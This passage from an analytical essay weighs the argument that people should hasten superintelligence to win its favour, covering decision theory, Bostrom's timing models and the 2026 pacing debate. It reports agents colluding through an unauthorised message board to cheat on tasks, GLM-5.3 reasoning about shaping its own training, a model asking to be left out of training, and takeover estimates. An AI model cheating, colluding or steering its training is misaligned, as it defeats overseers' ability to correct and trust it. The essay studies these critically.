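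MacAskill suggests judging both acts and characters by their consequences. On this view, which he calls global CDT, paying a particular blackmailer can be the right act even though the best sort of person to be is one who would refuse. Someone who can't become that sort of person just for blackmailers might do better to adopt a general rule against giving in and not reconsider it each time.

Giving in can also affect how other people treat her. Kokotajlo notes that even an agent who cares only about consequences won't hand his lunch money to a bully if he expects this to invite more bullying. If she lets people know that she will give money because of an imagined punishment, a fundraiser can describe a worse punishment and ask for more, even if no one ever builds the system.

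## How uncertainty about the system's values affects the calculation

Refusing to give in can protect people from threats, but it doesn't help them decide how to respond to an honest offer, or to a system that would punish them however it expected them to act. To decide that, they need some idea of what the system would value. The earlier calculation about a woman with $1,000 to give counted only the systems that would be pleased with her, but others might be displeased.

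Let *f* be the chance that her gift wins the favour of a system that approves of haste, and let *G* be the value of that favour to her. Let *r* be the chance that the gift turns a system that resents haste against her, and let *L* be her loss if it does. If the gift costs her *c*, it is worth

*f* × *G* − *r* × *L* − *c*

In the earlier example, *c* was $1,000, *G* was $10 million and *f* was 0.2⁵, or 32 in 100,000. Suppose she would also lose $10 million by making an enemy of the system.

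| Chance of winning favour | Chance of causing resentment | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 in 100,000 | 0 | $2,200 |
| 32 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | $1,200 |
| 32 in 100,000 | 22 in 100,000 | $0 |
| 32 in 100,000 | 32 in 100,000 | −$1,000 |
| 32 in 100,000 | 42 in 100,000 | −$2,000 |

She can get from the top row to the bottom one by changing a single guess by less than one in 2,000. (The sum still leaves out any harm that haste does to other people.)

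When the possible gain and loss are equal, the gift is worth making only if *f* exceeds *r* by more than *c* ÷ *G*, which is one in 10,000 here. Raising the possible gain and loss to $10 billion lowers this threshold to one in ten million. If she puts the chance of favour at 321 in a million and the chance of resentment at 320 in a million, the gift has an expected value of $9,000. If she swaps the two figures, it has an expected loss of $11,000. Larger stakes made her conclusion safer when she ignored the resentful systems, but once she counts them, larger stakes allow a smaller mistake to reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate either chance to the nearest one in a million.

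### Many gods

Pascal's wager has the same weakness. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because a believer who is right gains infinite happiness and a believer who is wrong loses little. Denis Diderot answered that an imam could reason the same way. This became known as the many-gods objection, which holds that other possible gods would reward the opposite conduct. One might punish people who believed for selfish reasons, and another might reward honest doubt. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value, so the calculation gives belief and doubt the same value.

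With finite stakes the probabilities matter, so anyone who makes the acceleration argument has to consider what sort of system people might build.

An aligned system would care about people. Suppose hurrying had doubled the risk of a disaster from 5% to 10%, but the disaster didn't happen. The system might disapprove of the people who hurried, as a passenger might disapprove of a driver who got her home early by running red lights. It could also decide that a delay would have led to more deaths than it prevented, or forgive everyone. But it would be odd for the system to reward someone if it knew from its records that they had put billions of people at greater risk to win its favour.

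Other systems might not care about people at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips would probably have no interest in the people who had helped it, though it could use the atoms in their bodies as raw material.

Some systems might punish recklessness. English and American law punishes drunk drivers who hit nobody, but it generally doesn't punish a stranger who walks past a drowning man. A system that learned about blame from human writing might therefore more readily blame people who endangered others than people who failed to help build it.

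### The case for an earlier start

The best reply to the many-gods objection is that these possibilities don't cancel out, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with an earlier start. This reply relies on instrumental convergence, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and later Bostrom developed. It is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a machine told to fetch the coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

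Some present AI agents already seem to value staying in operation only as far as it helps with their task. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI had unintentionally given its agents problems with no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 of the agents set up an unauthorised message board and worked together to cheat. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, noted that they put some effort into getting better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that it might be useful to the group in general. Some agents also sacrificed their own working environments to send information to the others.

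Instrumental convergence gives the acceleration argument an advantage over Pascal's wager, because it is a reason to expect that most possible AI systems would want to have started sooner. There is no similar reason to expect that most possible gods would want worship. A person who fears the basilisk can therefore argue that a system is more likely to punish people for holding back than for helping.

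The advantage of running earlier is smaller than it looks because it applies only to goals that add up over time, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A system that only wants to do what its current users ask has no particular reason to care when it first ran.

A system that would prefer to have existed sooner also wouldn't necessarily reward anyone. Rewards use resources, and if nearly any system would want resources, as the instrumental convergence hypothesis holds, then most systems would have a reason not to give rewards.

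Suppose the woman thinks that 90% of the systems people might build would prefer to have existed sooner, and only 1% would resent haste. She might still expect the resentful ones to be more likely to act, because a system that resents recklessness cares about how people behaved, while a system that wanted an earlier start cares only about the result. If one in 1,000 of the systems that wanted an earlier start would reward her, and one in ten of the resentful ones would punish her, then *f* is 0.0009 and *r* is 0.001. With $10 million at stake either way, the gift is worth:

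$9,000 − $10,000 − $1,000 = −$2,000

These figures are guesses, and a supporter of the argument could choose others. But they would have to defend a figure for how often such systems give rewards, and instrumental convergence doesn't provide one.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe how an AI could make its promises believable by rewriting its own goals so that it would hate to break its word. This works only if other agents can see at least part of the change, which nobody can do before the system exists. They also think that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably leave its goals as they were. They add that an AI able to rewrite itself has less reason to protect its reputation, because it could cheat someone and then change its goals again to win back trust.

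### Rival systems

Each possible system might like to have existed sooner, but most would prefer their rivals to exist later or never. Suppose two companies are each building a superintelligence, and whichever system comes first will take control and prevent the other from running. If the woman gives $1,000 to one company, she helps that company's system and harms its rival.

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the winner will settle accounts, with $10 million for people who backed it and an equal penalty for people who backed its rival. If *w* is the chance that her company wins, her gift is worth:

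0.001 × (*w* − (1 − *w*)) × $10,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive only if *w* is above 55%. She gains by picking the winner, and it makes no difference to her whether AI as a whole arrives sooner.

A system that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks could be as different from each other as they are from us, and each would lose nearly everything if the other took over. This counts against the reply, made by some people who fear the basilisk, that all systems without human values would share an interest in punishing those who held back and would act almost like a single system.

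Haste could also change which system people build. A company would use different data, chips and methods in 2030 than in 2032, so the system it trained could have different goals. Parfit similarly argued that if your parents had waited a few months to conceive, they would have had a different child. A superintelligence may find that it would never have existed if people had hurried more, which would give it as much reason to thank those who slowed AI down as those who sped it up.

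This point is weaker if most of the likely systems share a goal. A system that only wants the universe to contain more paperclips would value those made by an earlier system just as much as its own. Even so, it should care much more about which system ends up in control than about when that happens. If it expects to make paperclips for a billion years, it loses only about a billionth of that time by starting a year late. It should prefer the delay if waiting makes it even a billionth more likely that a system with its goal, rather than a rival's, ends up in control.

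### Tiny chances of vast rewards

A supporter might respond that if the woman thinks favour is even slightly more likely than resentment, a large enough reward will outweigh any sacrifice she makes.

Yudkowsky described the trouble with this kind of reasoning in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill people unless you give him five dollars. The number of people is so large that the universe doesn't have enough atoms to write it in ordinary digits. You are almost sure he is lying, but unless you are unimaginably sure, the expected loss of life outweighs the five dollars.

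Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon meets Pascal. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to bring back twice its contents the next day. When Pascal says he probably won't, the mugger replies that if there is a one in 1,000 chance he is honest, Pascal should accept a promise of 2,000 times the money. Pascal answers that such a large payment is even less likely than that. But the mugger keeps raising the offer, and when he reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, Pascal hands over the wallet.

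The mugger wins because he can always promise more, and Pascal's doubts don't grow as fast as the offer. Anyone who maximizes expected value without limit can be robbed this way repeatedly.

One response is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. If nothing that could happen to the woman is worth more than $10 million to her, no promise can justify giving up $1,000 at odds worse than one in 10,000. A limit is awkward in ethics, because it implies that beyond some point saving another million lives hardly matters. It is easier to accept for self-interest, which the acceleration argument appeals to. Few people would think a trillion happy years a thousand times as good for them as a billion.

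Another response is to doubt a promise more the larger it is. If a promise becomes ten times less likely to be true whenever it becomes ten times larger, making it larger doesn't raise its expected value. A one in 10,000 chance of $1 million and a one in ten million chance of $1 billion both have an expected value of $100. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a rule of this kind for claims that one person can affect a vast number of others. Yudkowsky pointed out that following the rule would mean rejecting such a claim even if the evidence for it looked overwhelming. The rule is also less help against a promise of a very long and happy life for one person, because that promise affects nobody else.

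In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends ignoring probabilities that are small enough. Critics object that small risks add up. A factory that exposes each of a billion people to a one in a million chance of death will kill about 1,000 of them, so its owner can't treat the risk as zero just because it is tiny for each person.

These responses work well against versions of the acceleration argument that rely on eternal bliss or torture. They are weaker against the case of the woman who thinks she has a one in 3,100 chance of gaining $10 million. Wearing a seat belt is sensible even though it is far less likely than that to save your life on any one trip. Supporters of the argument can also fairly say that many experts expect superintelligence, unlike the mugger's magic powers. With the smaller stakes, their difficulty is that they don't know whether *f* is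 larger than *r*.

### Two kinds of cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguishes two ways of not knowing what an act will lead to. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay a few cars, which changes when the drivers get home and perhaps which children they have. One of their descendants might be a tyrant. But not helping her could also lead to a tyrant, and you have no evidence that either is more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. It is reasonable to treat the unknown effects as equally likely, let them cancel out, and help the old woman.

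Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. If you give money to a charity that distributes bed nets, there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects. The nets prevent deaths from malaria, but they may also change the size of the population, and economists can argue about whether that helps or harms later generations. The considerations on each side are different in kind, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other, so you can't assume that they cancel out or justify a precise figure for the difference.

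Uncertainty about the future system's values is a case of complex cluelessness, because there are real reasons on both sides. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect systems to welcome haste. The reasons on the other side are the rivalry between systems, their lack of any motive to pay, and the possibility that an aligned system would resent haste. If this were simple cluelessness, the favourable and hostile systems would cancel out, the many-gods objection would succeed, and the woman would keep her $1,000.

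Some philosophers represent this uncertainty with a range instead of a single probability. Suppose the woman can say only that *f* − *r* lies somewhere between −5 and +5 in 10,000. With $10 million at stake either way, her gift is worth anything from −$6,000 to +$4,000. A cautious rule, based on the worst figure in the range, requires her to keep the money. A more permissive rule allows her to give it or keep it. A rule based only on the best figure requires her to give it. But that rule would also require her to give $1,000 to a campaign to slow AI down, since that gift has the same range if the campaign would please the systems that resent haste and annoy the ones that welcome it.

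### Choosing what the system will want

The system's values aren't settled yet, and people will partly determine them by how they build it. So far the woman has treated those values as an unknown fact, like the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. But it is somewhat circular to ask what the system will want in order to decide how to build it, because the answer depends partly on that decision.

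Companies already make choices of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI intends its document to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour these companies aim for now will still strongly influence later, more powerful models. If so, the people writing these documents today can make a future system more or less likely to hold grudges.

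Models also learn from what people write about AI, and from what earlier models wrote. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing search engine briefly produced a chatbot persona called Sydney, which became famous for its apparent sincerity and its unusual attitude to humans. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) attributes the persona mostly to the accidental effects of long, strange instructions, and probably also of imperfect training and a poor method of choosing each word. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but Sydney's words had already spread through social media, blogs and newspapers. From there they entered the training data of later models, which can now imitate the persona. Training data also includes stories about vengeful superintelligences. Nobody knows how much effect these stories have, but people who spread the basilisk as a prediction may make it slightly more accurate.

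How others treat an AI could also shape its goals after it exists. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip-making AI that comes to believe its programmers will switch it off. It rewrites itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. In a world with many equally powerful AI systems, they argue, competition might push all of them towards nearly the same goals, even if they started with different ones. An AI with no rivals would have little reason to change. Predicting how a system would treat people would therefore require knowing how strong its rivals were as well as what its original goals were.

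Uncertainty about the system's values makes little practical difference to one person with $1,000 to give. Her gift will hardly affect those values, so she can treat them as fixed even though she doesn't know what they are. But a large company, a government or humanity as a whole can influence them. If everyone hurried to build the system in the hope of a reward, they would have less time to learn how to give it the values they wanted, including gratitude. They would do better to use their influence to build a system that treats people well whether or not those people helped create it.

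### How present models treat people and AI

The nearest thing to a real grudge involved Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose published an account of a strange conversation with it, which spread widely. His New York Times article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) reports that for months afterward, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots that seemed hostile whenever his name came up. When a user asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose, it produced several paragraphs of abuse that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." According to Longreads, which published an excerpt of the article, Meta's model had no connection with Microsoft and came out more than a year after Sydney. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Roose's situation to a real-life Roko's basilisk.

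Roose concluded that the chatbots had learned to associate his name with Sydney's downfall and saw him as a threat. A simpler explanation is that language models learn to continue text plausibly, and many people had written that Roose got Sydney shut down. A bitter answer fits that story whether or not the model has any attitude to him. Mark Riedl, whom Roose interviewed, called chatbots "highly suggestible" and said that they can memorise text that someone puts on the internet. Such answers depend on what people publish, so many friendlier articles could make them less hostile. Llama 3 also did nothing to Roose beyond insulting him.

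In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour AI over people when making choices. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, had language models write rival descriptions of the same items, then asked models to recommend one of each pair. The models saw every pair in both orders and were not told which description came from an AI. Because the AI descriptions might have been better, the researchers also asked 13 human assistants to choose, with six for each kind of item.

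| Item | People who preferred GPT-4's text | Models that preferred GPT-4's text | People who preferred GPT-3.5's text | Models that preferred GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The percentages are shares of all choices. In every case but one, the models preferred the AI's text more often than people did, and the gap was largest for products. Laurito and colleagues worry that if companies let models make decisions, people who can't afford AI help with their writing will lose out. They call the human comparison preliminary because it was small.

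This is good evidence of a preference for a style of writing, but not of loyalty to other AI systems, because the models were given only the text and didn't need to recognise its author. Other trivial features also affected their choices. For example, GPT-4 picked whichever film was presented first 73% of the time. The models in the study are also several generations old. Fear that a superintelligence would share this bias would be a better reason to have a chatbot edit one's job application than to help build the superintelligence.

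A finding from October 2026 bears more directly on what a future system will want. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, which the researchers were reading for the safety lab Apollo Research. The model occasionally considered how its present actions might affect future models, and took this into account when deciding what to do. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common later. The researchers hadn't tried to bring out this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that made no mention of training.

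In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They give no figure for how often this happens. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's habit, during training, of working out how to score well. They are concerned because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until its training was over, and so keep those goals. OpenAI has since described similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes asked the company to leave its output out of training or to mark it down, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

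None of this reasoning was about who had helped to create AI or who deserved a reward. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) also quotes GLM-5.3 writing that resisting shutdown was a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced", which counts against the idea that every capable system will value its own existence. A model can write this without meaning it, and a superintelligence might have very different goals. But GLM-5.3 was treating the values of future models as something that conduct today would help to decide, whereas in the acceleration argument they are a fact to discover and obey.

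## What one contribution changes and what speed costs

The sixth premise of the acceleration argument is that helping costs little compared with what the system could give or take away. So far, the woman with $1,000 has counted only her own money as the cost. But if her gift speeds up AI, other people are affected too, and if it doesn't, the system has no reason to reward her.

### One person's share

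Suppose 100,000 people together bring a superintelligence forward by a year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so an equal share is about five minutes.

Five minutes could still earn a large reward. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, or about $1 billion every five minutes. A system that controlled an economy of that size could give each of the 100,000 people $10 million using only 1% of what it gained by arriving a year early.

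Most people's real share would be much smaller. Suppose it costs an extra $100 billion to bring the system forward by a year. The woman's $1,000 then brings it forward by about a third of a second. If the system pays her at the same rate of 1%, she gets $10,000 instead of $10 million. With the earlier probability of 0.2⁵, her gift has an expected return of $3.20. To break even, she would need a one in ten chance that the system pays.

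An engineer can do more, but if she turns down a job, the company will usually hire someone else. If she would get 10% more done than that person, her effect is only the extra 10%, which reduces an equal share of five minutes to about half a minute.

The head of a laboratory has far more influence. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about 11,500 equal shares. Amodei used his influence to slow down even though he is one of the few people who might earn a large reward for speed. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One company's delay may therefore have more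 effect on who builds the first superintelligence than on when it arrives.

These calculations assume that the system rewards results. It might instead reward effort, including that of an engineer who spent ten years on a method that failed. Or it might reward loyalty, which a person could show without bringing AI any closer. A system that only wanted to exist sooner would have most reason to reward results, but it would then owe more to a chip manufacturer who cared only about profit than to a devoted supporter with $1,000. It might even owe something to a critic whose warnings about the power of AI had attracted investors.

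### What haste costs other people

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). If a superintelligence could end death as soon as it arrived, each of the 100,000 contributors would save about 620 lives through an equal share of the speedup, which is about five minutes.

But hurrying also leaves less time to work on alignment. Suppose that building the system a year sooner adds one percentage point to the risk that it kills everyone. One contributor's equal share of that added risk is one in ten million, or 800 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

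| Extra risk of extinction from a year's haste | Lives saved by an equal share | Expected deaths from an equal share | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 620 | 160 | 460 saved |
| 0.78 percentage points | 620 | 620 | None |
| 2 percentage points | 620 | 1,600 | 980 lost |

Nobody can estimate the extra risk precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below 0.78 points. The table also overstates the benefit of speed, since even a superintelligence would need time to develop and distribute cures.

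A selfish contributor can ignore nearly all of this. Suppose a year's haste adds one percentage point of risk, and she values her own life at $10 million. Her five minutes increase her own risk by one in ten million, which costs her $1. If she has a 0.2⁵ chance of a $10 million reward, she expects to gain $3,200. But if all 100,000 contributors reason this way, each bears the whole percentage point of risk, which costs each of them $100,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 100,000 players, and everyone else on Earth bears the same risk with no chance of a reward.

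Helpers could also lose their reward if haste produces a system that rewards no one. Suppose that building the system a year earlier reduces the chance that it rewards its helpers from 20% to 19%. Helpers would then get any reward sooner but be 5% less likely to get it. That is worthwhile only for someone with more than a 5% chance of dying during the extra year of waiting.

### A case for speed without favours

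Bostrom makes a case for speed that doesn't depend on an AI being grateful to anyone. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Most people alive today will die within a few decades without superintelligence, but if it is developed they might get cures for disease and ageing, whether or not they helped to build it.

He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest model assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

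(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If the system added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's advice is more cautious when people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1 ÷ *k*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

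Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if people launch today, *k* is the rate at which that risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the formula is immediately when the risk starts at 5%, after about eight months when it starts at 20%, and after more than nine years when it starts at 50%.

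These answers depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. In a world of 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Real death rates are low for the young and rise later, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. If the annual death rate is 1% instead, the recommended delay for a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to more than eight years.

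In Bostrom's more detailed models, caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, as does reluctance to gamble with one's life. Expecting a much better quality of life after launch favours an earlier date, as does giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system becomes capable enough, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Much of the case for moving quickly at first depends on being able to pause later.

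The paper sets aside simulations, trade between superintelligences and decision theories that don't rely on causation, so its argument doesn't support the idea that an AI will reward its helpers. Bostrom considers these topics important but harder to deal with, and in other work he has suggested that superintelligences elsewhere might favour speed.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that its calculation leaves out future generations. He also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. In his view, developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's calculation he has more to gain from an early launch than most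 people.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" defence, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when critics object. Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström dreads policymakers taking the results literally.

Bostrom states the limits of his argument. He leaves future generations for later work, and notes that his 2003 paper showed that counting them could justify very long delays. He also points out that nobody fully controls the date, and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. He worries that attempts to slow AI down could backfire. For example, people might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. But efforts to speed AI up can backfire too, and a plan to hurry now and pause later could fail if competition made the pause impossible.

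### The debate over pace in 2026

Many people who build AI now doubt that their companies could slow down on their own. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

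The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, in case one became necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces their explanation that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in the same terms as the two-player game.

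Amodei signed the letter and called for a slowdown in September. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing laws to slow AI development. He still considers stopping it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the proposed laws would require companies to assess risks, submit to independent audits and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Anthropic is adopting its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

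Critics disagree about what is wrong with this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls it "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with the rules and startups can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposals but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "still woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic makes its rivals race by racing to lead the industry. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Eleven weeks after his September essay, the United States had passed no new laws on the subject.

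Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models with human feedback and joined OpenAI's board in September, is more alarmed. In lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). If development continues as fast as possible, he considers a takeover "something like a coin flip". He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

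These are one expert's judgements, and other experts would give lower figures. A takeover also might not kill everyone, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. But his estimate would change the result of Bostrom's formula. If there is a 50% chance of a takeover and half of takeovers would kill everyone, the risk of extinction starts at 25%. If that risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under the formula is almost three years, or nearly 11 with a death rate of 1%. Someone could therefore share Bostrom's values and still want AI development to slow down.

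### How large the favour would have to be

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to work on AI, and her work would bring superintelligence forward by five minutes, a full equal share. If she thinks that arriving a year sooner adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, then by her estimate her work saves 460 lives on balance. That gives her a good reason to do it even if no AI ever rewards her.

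If she thinks it adds two percentage points, her work causes a net loss of 980 lives. Even if she would give up only $10,000 to save a stranger's life, the reward's expected value would have to exceed $9.8 million to change her mind. Her chance of getting the reward is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so the reward itself would have to be worth about $31 billion to her.

An engineer who cares only about herself needs a smaller favour. Suppose she dislikes the job enough to want an extra $50,000 before she takes it. If the system's favour would gain her $10 million and its resentment would lose her the same amount, the chance of favour would have to exceed the chance of resentment by half a percentage point. That gap is about 16 times the chance of favour in the earlier example, which ignored resentment.

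## The preferences of superintelligences elsewhere

The acceleration argument concerns a system that people on Earth haven't built yet. If superintelligences already exist elsewhere, they may have preferences about what we build, and nobody here helped choose those preferences. Bostrom explored this possibility in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The paper is an early draft of short, heavily hedged claims, and it doesn't try to weigh every relevant argument.

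### Why there might be a host

"Cosmic host" is Bostrom's term for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of reality. Its members could be civilisations that span galaxies, people running a simulation that contains us, superintelligent AI systems or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because one could exist in several separate ways.

One reason to think that advanced civilisations exist elsewhere is that the universe is very large. If it is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many of them. Even a finite universe could be big enough to contain many. The part astronomers can see may contain none, so the nearest one could be too far away ever to reach us. Some theories in physics also predict a vast number of other universes.

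Another possibility is that we live in a computer simulation, in which case whoever runs it belongs to the host. Bostrom notes that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics could make this more likely. For example, suppose a quantum coin toss decided whether a civilisation would arise that runs 999 simulations of worlds like ours. If only one result of the toss really happened, there is about a 50% chance that we are in a simulation. If both results happened in different branches of reality, there are two real worlds and 999 simulated ones, so the chance is 999 in 1,001. (The first figure assumes that our existence is not itself evidence for a more crowded reality, which some philosophers dispute.)

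Bostrom also counts any superintelligence that humans create later. The system in the acceleration argument might therefore join the host one day.

### Influence without control

Some members of the host may be unable to reach Earth, while others, such as a simulator or a god, might be able to intervene but choose not to. Bostrom compares this second group to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. The parents could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it, but they don't, out of respect for the child's freedom.

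A distant superintelligence could still influence us acausally if we cared about what happened where it lives. Suppose it wants Earth's future AI to leave certain stars alone, and people on Earth want happy creatures to exist in its galaxy. It predicts what we will do, and creates the creatures only if it expects us to leave the stars alone. If we know this, we have a reason to leave them alone.

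This is acausal trade, and it has the same weakness as a promise from a future AI, because people know too little about the other party. We know even less about a distant superintelligence than about a system built on Earth, which would at least begin with human technology and data. Bostrom acknowledges that people know little about what the host wants and often have no motivation to provide it, so the host may have very little influence on Earth now.

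The host could also gain direct control over people later. Aliens might arrive, a simulator might start intervening, or a superintelligence built on Earth might become part of the host. Anyone who expects this has an ordinary selfish reason to stay on good terms with the host. But they would have to know what it wanted, and the many-gods objection applies to a host as much as to a future AI.

### Norms that nobody has heard

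Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms, somewhat as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Its members might instead be in conflict or ignore each other, but he describes several ways they could come to agree. Advanced societies might converge on similar values once they have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. Members with different values might cooperate by modelling each other's choices. Most civilisations that fail to align their AI might even fail in the same way, and so produce systems with the same goal.

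If there are such norms, we might have moral as well as selfish reasons to follow them. Morality might partly consist of these norms. The host might also understand morality better than we do, since it would be far ahead of us in almost every other kind of knowledge. Or we might owe the host ordinary consideration. In Bostrom's example, all the other passengers in a train's sleeping compartment have asked to keep the window open, and you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it.

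The comparison works because the passengers have said what they want, but nobody on Earth has heard from the host. Bostrom writes much more about how people should regard the host's norms than about what those norms require. He recommends humility. For example, he thinks we shouldn't insist on our own idea of how much influence each civilisation deserves, because the host might give one vote to each person, each civilisation or each joule of available energy. This is sensible advice about not overestimating our importance, but an AI company can't use it to decide whether to train its next model this year or next.

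Many advanced civilisations might also have no interest in what we do. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that some might be dormant for billions of years, waiting for the universe to cool so they can compute more efficiently. Others might hide from potential enemies, or stay silent because contact would make younger civilisations too much like themselves. If most civilisations are like this, only a minority have preferences about Earth.

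The moral reasons to follow the host's norms also depend on how the host maintains them. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can enforce it with almost no effort, obeying may be prudent, but the rule has much less moral authority than one that many civilisations keep because they expect each other to.

### Whether the host would want us to hurry

Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence because it would be better than we are at working out what the host wants and doing it. A superintelligence that shared the host's goals would pose little risk to the host. If it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, it would shut itself down. A less devoted one could still be a useful trading partner, but a quarrelsome one might be worse for the host than none.

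The host's view of the date depends on three effects of delay.

| Effect of delay | Importance to the host, in Bostrom's view | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Probably minor | Mixed |
| The chance that we ever build superintelligence changes | Probably important | Avoiding delays that could become permanent |
| The character of the superintelligence changes | Potentially important | Unclear |

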